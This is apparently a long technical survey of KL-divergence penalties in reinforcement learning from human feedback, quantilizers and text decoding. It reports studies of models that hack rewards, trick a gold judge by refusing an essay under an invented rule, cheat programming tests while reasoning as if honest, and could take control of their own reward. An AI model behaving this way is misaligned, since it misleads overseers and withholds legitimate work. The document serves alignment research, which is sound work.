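A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example. A bell curve has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy earns as much reward as one likes at a KL as close to zero as one likes. When errors cause the heavy tail, that policy can be no more useful than the reference model. The proof constructs the policy as follows:

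1. Choose a number c and a large threshold t. Copy the reference model, except that answers with an error above t get a total probability of c/t.
2. The average error rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the answers now have an error of t or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability of an error above t under the reference model.
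4. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The KL divergence therefore shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the average error stays up by c.

The next table shows the KL cost of raising the average error by at least 10 in two ways, under three kinds of tail:

| Tail of the error | Error above 1,000 in 1% of answers | Error above 100,000 in 0.01% of answers |
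|---|---|---|
| Heavy, P(t) = 1/t³ | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| Light, P(t) = e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Light, bell curve | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, hacking becomes cheaper as it becomes rarer and more extreme. A policy that hacks once in 10,000 answers has a KL of 0.0024, and Ziegler and colleagues' target for the sentiment task was 10. The policy makes the hacked answers 100 billion times as common as they were, but KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 25, and only one answer in 10,000 contributes it. (A chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio itself, would charge far more.)

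The formula for the optimal policy also fails when rewards are unbounded and have a heavy tail. The sum Z is then infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

When the error has light tails, a limit on KL also limits the average error, which vanishes as KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes utility grow without bound, so over-optimisation never sets in.

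They then examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores closely followed a bell curve, while the results for Starling were ambiguous. On text written by a chat model, a more realistic test, Starling's scores were also close to a bell curve.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would increase KL divergence by 13.35 and average reward by about 0.02, so the penalty works in this case. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and later reward models may behave differently.

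If reward models have light tails, Gao and colleagues should not have seen gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors are not independent of utility. In their example, utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Answers with a utility between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored exactly. Although the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility, the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores never lifts utility above 1.

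The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and KL both grow large. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophe, but it would work poorly for some tasks. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Tests on newer models

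Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the penalty experiment with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on its scores, then used that judge to train Llama-3.1-8B with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting, and none of the four penalties led to a better result under the gold judge.

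The same study shows that the gold judge can be fooled too, which is a weakness in all experiments of this kind. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with judges that reason before they give a score, and these policies did extremely well under the gold judge by tricking it. One policy got top marks from the gold judge for refusing to write an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. It cited an invented rule against writing essays and added a note that the refusal was correct.

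The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge. In creative writing, the policy scored about 90%, compared with a baseline of 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gold reward is also a model, so a rising gold score can be a sign of reward hacking too. These runs had no KL penalty, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented the trick.

One reason the penalty performs weakly may be that it ignores where the reward is wrong. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that hacking often starts when a reward model scores a bad answer above that average. The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so it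 restrains both good and bad departures from the reference model.

The penalty can slow learning. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, added a penalty with β = 0.001 because the model had begun to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. The reward stopped improving, and limiting the size of each update gave better results.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping the penalty is risky when a reward model or a language model does the scoring. But their alternative, gradient regularisation, outperformed the penalty in their experiments.

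The penalty has helped in at least one recent case. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines training on rewards based on a model's own confidence instead of an outside check. Such training can collapse, and a penalty with β = 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

With a checking program as the reward, there is a limit that no choice of β can remove. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that a wrong answer that the program accepts earns the same reward as a right one. The ideal optimum therefore keeps the reference model's odds between them. Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time:

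| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.007% |

Right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones by three to one in every row. A stronger penalty reduces reward hacking, but it reduces right answers in the same proportion.

Actual training can depart from this ratio in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems using only the reward. Their checker also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers. When each accepted wrong answer counted on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. With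 the learning rate tripled, it rose by an average of 60 percentage points.

The difference arises because all problems share the model's parameters. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on the others, and when the checker accepts it, the model becomes more likely to. Developers can therefore repair the checker as well as adjust β. In the same experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues advise first fixing the errors that the model already makes on many problems.

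## When the reference model makes harmful behaviour cheap

A KL penalty discourages a policy from giving answers that the reference model rarely gives, whether or not they are harmful. The penalty is therefore small for a harmful answer that the reference model gives fairly often. Even a harmful answer that the reference model almost never gives can add little to the total penalty, because KL divergence is an average over all of the policy's answers.

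### What one nat buys

Suppose the reference model does something harmful in one answer in a million. A policy does it in one answer in ten and keeps the odds among all other answers unchanged. Harmful answers are now 100,000 times as common, so each has a log-ratio of 11.51, but they make up only a tenth of the average. The other answers have become slightly rarer and have a log-ratio of −0.105. The KL divergence is

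0.1 × 11.51 − 0.9 × 0.105 = 1.06 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. The next table gives the cost in nats for other cases:

| Harmful answers under the reference model | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.2 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.7 |

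If the reference model produced the harmful behaviour a thousand times less often, the KL divergence of a policy that shows it in 10% of its answers would rise by only 0.69 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL of 10 for the sentiment task. At that KL, a policy could show the behaviour in 76% of its answers even if the reference model shows it in only one in a million.

Training will not lead to such a policy unless the reward favours it, but when β is small, a slight advantage is enough.

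### Capping the ratio

Another kind of limit caps how many times more common any output can become than it is under the reference model. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her "quantilizer" ranks the reference model's possible outputs by reward and draws at random from the top tenth, or some other top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger she had in mind with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

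The quantilizer makes outputs in the best tenth ten times as probable and never produces the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 10, or 2.3 nats, more than twice that of the policy that does harm in one answer in ten. Yet the quantilizer does the same harm in at most one answer in 100,000. Its average amount of harm can't exceed ten times the reference model's, however bad the worst outputs are. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which outputs are harmful. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no output more than n times as probable.

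The cap restricts good outputs just as much. A brilliant answer that the reference model gives once in a million times can also appear at most once in 100,000. The online essay *When to use quantilization* therefore concludes that quantilization is best if some fairly common actions do much better than plain imitation, and that otherwise imitation is usually better.

The cap must also apply to a whole course of action, because an agent that draws from the best tenth at each of six steps can make a particular plan a million times as probable, enough to make a one-in-a-million plan certain.

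### A reference model that can't rule things out

Both limits work best if the reference model hardly ever does harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a model trained to imitate trustworthy people may not meet this condition, because a predictor that is unsure what people would do has to leave some probability for things they would never do.

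Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action and the model that imitates them takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard of training. If a policy copies the model, the KL divergence from the policy to the model is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take.

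To find out how much room this leaves, Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor, Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have generated the data, gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose this predictor imitates trusted people and serves as the reference model, and then some event E happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes from then on, and their proof keeps its total KL divergence from the reference model below

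Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits

Here K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. K(U) is for the reward function, K(E) is for recognising the event, and K(vξ) is for the target reward v times the probability ξ that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d is small. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the predictor's collection and write a variant that behaves identically until E has happened and then pursues the reward.
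2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of training data can therefore lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.
4. When E happens, the variants hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The reference model therefore gives any reward-seeking course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the log-ratio never exceeds Δ bits.

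If Δ were 20, for example, the variants would hold about a millionth of the weight, and switching to pursuing reward would add at most 14 nats of divergence from the reference model, however long the policy continued. After a few reward-seeking actions, the reference model gives further ones a high probability, so they add almost nothing.

More training data helps very little. It makes simple events that have never happened before harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Until such an event occurs, a policy can imitate the reference model and incur no penalty. The result is worrying if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent can only get it by taking control of its own reward.

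### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a real language model. The base model Mixtral-8x7B, which was also the reference model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy in training wrote the teacher's. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies, and the policy earned more reward for more positive ones. They had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, which either stopped the policy from learning or had no effect once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, so they built a policy with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

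With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). Because empty turns are short, the policy could collect many of these scores. Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few turns. With 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

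Doubling the length of the conversation within the same total KL budget halved the divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A policy can therefore change completely while its KL per token stays low, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple strategy that incurs only a small KL penalty against the reference model, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning near-maximal reward, as it does in the theorem. The theorem concerns a predictor that no computer can run, and it shows that a policy with a small penalty exists without showing that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so its failure is a warning about increasingly good predictors.

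Total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability, is a worse safeguard than KL. When it is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly. A finite KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference model.

Cohen and colleagues would change the reference model instead. They keep every model of the trusted people still plausible given the data, and give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the actions get 50% and 30%. The remaining 20% is the probability of asking a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL divergence of this cautious reference is also within that divergence of the trusted people.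 Cohen and colleagues don't know a practical way to build such a reference for a language model, and they concede that it could hold back a system capable of doing better than people.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In the teacher experiment, the bad behaviour increased the reward. The penalty may more easily prevent bad behaviour that is a side effect of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described such a side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. For instance, it may suggest self-harm to someone who asks about everyday life.

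Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of either insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. This was supervised fine-tuning, so they added the KL penalty to the imitation loss and computed the penalty on the training examples. The reference was the original model, which gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of general questions.

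GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training data. These are the shares of misaligned answers without the penalty and with a penalty of weight 0.1:

| Training data | General questions, without → with | Trained subject, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 52% → 26% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 23% → 9% |
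| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 52% → 36% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 17% → 7% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every case. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The last column measures how well the model learned the behaviour in the data. That behaviour was harmful here, but a customer's legitimate task may be just as unfamiliar to the reference model.

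The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. When the model was trained on medical advice, a weight of 0.03 halved broad misalignment without impairing learning of the trained subject. A weight of 0.3 eliminated broad misalignment but also prevented most of that learning, and misaligned answers on the trained subject fell to 7%. The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty brought broad misalignment back.

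### What the defence costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with the symbols' meanings changed, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a version with the usual meanings.

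Answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, also seemed far from what the reference model had learned, but the model reached 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. A possible reason is that the reference model gives nearly all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, so the new meaning is penalised heavily, whereas in Faroese it may spread its probability over many answers. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks resemble the arithmetic one.

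They also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, but only to 88% at β = 0.1 and 78% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it fell to 61%, lower than before training.

More selective defences often have smaller drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing 5% extra harmless examples into the training data, and they choose examples to which misaligned models assign a much higher perplexity than the aligned model does. This cut broad misalignment by 94% on average and let the model learn the altered arithmetic, although the model gave incoherent answers more often than under the KL penalty.

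In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised changes in 20 internal features that they had causally linked to misaligned answers. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced broad misalignment by 93% and performance on the trained task by 4%. A KL penalty gave less protection for the same amount of learning. But misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Increasing the KL penalty reduced misaligned answers from 30% to 4%, but it also reduced task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. Penalising drift in one monitored internal direction left 6% of answers misaligned and did not change accuracy.

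Developers can also choose where to measure the divergence. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues computed it only on about 300 examples of good general behaviour, which left the model freer to change on the task. For a model trained on harmful medical advice, this was among the best of seven methods, though more protection still meant less learning. The examples had to be relevant. In another experiment, training on greatest common divisor questions made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and only examples about greatest common divisors prevented this on such questions.

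When cheating directly raises the reward, the penalty is a weaker defence. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems whose tests they could cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat under most of the penalty weights tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

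With the KL penalty, there was less broad misalignment in some runs, but the models' written reasoning became less honest. They reasoned about solving the problem properly and then cheated. The penalty may explain this, since a long discussion of cheating adds more improbable tokens than a short trick does. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty was the cause. They also warn that misalignment may be harder to detect in models whose reasoning conceals their aims.

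## Why the most probable text is often dull, and when it is right

A likelihood bonus without an entropy bonus pushes a policy towards the reference model's most probable answer. That answer was a good joke in the four-joke example, but in real language models it is often much worse. Researchers discovered this when they tried to generate good text by searching for a model's most probable continuation.

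### What a search for the most probable text finds

No program can check every continuation, so researchers use approximate searches. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial texts, say 16. At each step it extends each one with every possible token and keeps the 16 results with the highest total log-probability.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used GPT-2 to compare such searches with human writing. One prompt described scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts credited the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. With 64 or more, the best continuation it found was to stop immediately. The paper calls such bland, incoherent or repetitive text *degeneration*.

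Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase that occurs at least three times in a row:

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
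| Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The searches did find highly probable text. At these perplexities, a 200-token passage from greedy decoding has a log-probability of about −81, compared with about −503 for a human passage of the same length, so the loops are not a sign that the search missed better and more probable text. Loops also reinforce themselves, because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, even if the phrase is random.

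Sampling from the full distribution avoids loops but often produces nonsense. In the unicorn test, it turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. Even if only 1% of draws came from the tail, 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one such token, and the model would have to continue from it.

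Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and draws the next token from the set. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). With p = 0.9, the first three tokens add up to 0.92, so the program drops "that" and draws "all" 48% of the time, "the" 36% and "your" 16%. The set is small where one token is nearly certain and can include up to about a thousand tokens where many are plausible.

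### Is the model at fault?

Holtzman and colleagues suspected that degeneration stems from a property of human language. People avoid stating the obvious, so their text regularly departs from the most predictable next word. If they are right, a larger model trained in the same way would not solve the problem.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective instead. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short phrases in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's top prediction for each next word was also too repetitive. It had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. They pointed out that ordinary training rewards the fit of the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks highest, although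 greedy decoding and beam search rely on that. It also never trains the model on its own continuations, where small errors accumulate.

Unlikelihood training adds a loss of −log(1 − p(c)) for each token c that the model should avoid. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives such a token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. In one version, the tokens to avoid are all those that appeared earlier in the text, except the true next token. In another, the model writes a continuation and the loss applies to every token in a repeated phrase. The second version substantially reduced degeneration in fewer than 1,500 updates. Human raters preferred text produced by beam search from the retrained model to text produced by nucleus sampling from the ordinary one.

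The improvement shows that training can remove loops, but it is weaker evidence about their cause, because a loss that penalises repetition should reduce it whatever the cause.

Repetitive training data may also make a model's output repetitive. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, recounts a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on data sorted by how repetitive it was. More repetitive data led to more repetitive output, and making the model ignore repeated words during training reduced the repetition in its output.

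But data may not be the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga repeatedly chose the most probable next token from models trained on the same collection of text, giving each model only the last two tokens as context. From 96 random starts, one model with about 400 million parameters ended up repeating a single token 46% of the time, while another of similar size did so 1% of the time. The test is narrow, since in most of the models checked the effect disappeared with 16 tokens of context.

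### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured text quality across the whole range of probabilities. They generated 30-token continuations with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and 146 raters judged 100 of the continuations on a five-point scale.

Average quality rose with log-probability up to −58.09 (a perplexity of about 7), then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the *likelihood trap*. For an opening about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of broken names, one at −86 made sense, and one at −23 mostly repeated the opening.

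Under 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point, so sampling rarely produces text in the trap, while searching for the most probable text leads directly to it. Training a policy to maximise the likelihood of its samples is also a form of search, so it leads there too. A policy that copies the reference model produces such text only as often as the reference model does.

The turning point is an average over many prompts. For some prompts, nearly half of the samples were more probable than −58.09, so a fixed cutoff would throw away good text along with bad.

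### A coin that usually lands heads

The most probable outcome can be unusual even when the model is perfect. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

Over 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads. Its log-probability is 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5, so it comes up about once in 38,000 tries. An ordinary result has about ten tails. Each sequence with exactly ten tails has a log-probability of 90 × log 0.9 + 10 × log 0.1, or −32.5, which makes it 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, which together make up 13% of all results. Sequences with between 5 and 15 tails make up 94%.

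Information theory calls these ordinary sequences the *typical set*. If the entropy is H per symbol, the typical set contains every sequence y of length T for which

| −log p(y)/T − H | < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For the coin, H is 0.325 nats per flip, so 100 flips carry 32.5 nats on average. With ε = 0.11, the typical set consists of exactly the sequences with 5 to 15 tails. All heads is not among them, since it carries only 0.105 nats per flip. For longer sequences the same tolerance captures an even larger share of results, and at 1,000 flips it captures practically all of them.

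As with the jokes, always giving the most probable output imitates the source poorly. Answering "all heads" every time has a KL divergence of 10.5 nats from the coin, while flipping an identical coin has a divergence of zero.

The coin example explains why the most probable text need not resemble ordinary text, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 makes a loop so probable. Part of the reason may be that training can hardly correct a probability that is too high when the passage is still very rare. A passage with a log-probability of −81 comes up about once in 10^35 samples. No collection of text is large enough to show that this is too often, and the overestimate barely increases the model's training loss. Such errors can therefore build up among the passages that a search for the most probable text examines.

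### Text that carries a normal amount of information

The negative log-probability of a text is also called its information content. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow.

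They tested the idea with a GPT-2 model that wrote stories and another model that summarised news. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 samples, then generated text with several methods, including beam search and nucleus sampling. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 examples.

The information content of human text and the best-rated model text clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated text tended to have far less information. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did. Texts inside that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

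This supports the half of the hypothesis about dull text. Nearly all the methods favour probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the range allows, and the experiment provides little evidence about the other half. It also covered only English. The theorem that nearly all long samples are typical does not strictly apply, because it requires a source with stable long-run statistics, and most neural language models do not meet its conditions.

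The hypothesis also requires the model's entropy to be close to that of human language. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's samples had a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text. The human text was therefore more probable than the model's typical output, though far less probable than its repetitive loops.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, turned the idea into a method that applies it to every token:

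1. Compute the probability of each possible next token and the entropy of this distribution.
2. For each token, compute the distance between its information content and the entropy.
3. Starting with the smallest distance, collect tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ.
4. Rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and draw a token.

In the "So long and thanks for" example, the entropy is 1.21 nats. The word "the" carries 1.11 nats, "all" 0.82, "your" 1.90 and "that" 2.53, so "the" ranks first because it is closest to the entropy, and "all" ranks second. With τ = 0.2, the program always chooses "the", even though "all" is more probable. With τ = 0.9, it keeps "the", "all" and "your", as nucleus sampling did.

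In story writing, the advantage of locally typical sampling was hard to detect. Average human ratings for all the methods tested were between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02, and human stories scored 4.12. Locally typical sampling had the highest rating with τ = 0.2, but it scored only 0.78 on an automatic measure of similarity to human text, compared with 0.96 at τ = 0.95.

Typical tokens do not guarantee a typical text, either. For the 90% coin, the surprisal of heads is closer to the entropy than that of tails, and the probability of heads alone reaches τ = 0.9. Locally typical sampling at that setting would therefore produce heads every time, as would nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

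### When there is one right answer

In the examples so far, many different continuations would have been acceptable. But a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so variety in the final answer has no value. A more probable answer can then be a better one, if the model assigns more probability to the right answer than to wrong ones.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model. They raise the probability of each whole text to a power α greater than 1 and rescale, which shifts probability from less probable texts to more probable ones. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and as α grows, the method approaches always choosing the most probable text.

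Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and two wrong ones 30% and 20% of the time. At α = 4, the right answer's share rises to 87%. If the right answer is instead the one at 30%, its share falls to 11%. For the four equally good jokes, the first joke's share rises from 40% to 72% and the fourth's falls from 10% to 0.3%, with no gain in quality.

Lowering the temperature, a standard way to make sampling less random, is a similar operation on single tokens. It raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales before every draw, without regard to what follows. In an example from Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, a text starts with A or B with equal probability. The two possible texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. Changing the temperature leaves A and B equally likely, but sharpening whole texts with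 α = 2 raises the probability of A to 58%, because the most probable text starts with A.

Nobody can add up the sharpened probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the old and new versions. If the rewrite came straight from the base model, accept it whenever it is more probable. Otherwise accept it with probability (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). At α = 4, a version half as probable has a one-in-eight chance.
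4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

(In practice they draw rewrites at a low temperature, which requires a correction to the formula in step 3.)

The method needs no training and no checking program, but on mathematics it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a version that had reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

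| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and did better in programming. But sampling at a low temperature also achieved 19 of the 25 percentage points gained in mathematics. The best value of α in these tests was 4. Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily the best way to reason.

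An earlier attempt to sharpen the distribution over whole texts had failed. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues drew samples from GPT-2, kept the more probable ones more often, and discarded any more probable than the turning point of the likelihood trap. Raters liked the results less than those of any other method tested. In another comparison, raters preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to ordinary samples with the same total log-probability, so something other than likelihood made those texts better.

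The task may explain part of the difference, since GPT-2 was continuing passages that had no single right continuation, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Karan and Du also saw gains over ordinary sampling on a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4-turbo. Their models were far more capable than GPT-2.

### How far the gains from sharpening go

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the sharpened distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is β(α − 1) times the log-probability under the base model.

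Talwar and colleagues doubt that Karan and Du's algorithm samples from this distribution in practice. The probabilities it compares differ by so many orders of magnitude that it accepts more probable versions and rejects nearly everything else, almost regardless of α. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a method that extends many partial texts in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Talwar and colleagues found that with 64 partial texts, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

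A much simpler procedure achieved most of the same gains. It generates several low-temperature samples in parallel and, at regular intervals, keeps and duplicates the most probable ones. This is closely related to beam search, which gave poor results on the unicorn story.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, and these models came much closer to it than the earlier methods did. They were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well.

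Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, examined when probability correlates with correctness, using eight ways of generating text and six benchmarks. When they compared answers to different questions within a benchmark, the more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, most strongly in mathematics. The main exception was a test of following formatting and other instructions, where base models' more probable answers were less likely to be correct.

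However, settings that made the output more probable did not reliably make it more accurate. Probability was also a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was correct, although it was more useful when the model got more of the answers right. A plausible reading is that high probability often marks a question the model can handle. That helps someone decide which questions to trust the model on, but helps much less in choosing among its answers to one question.

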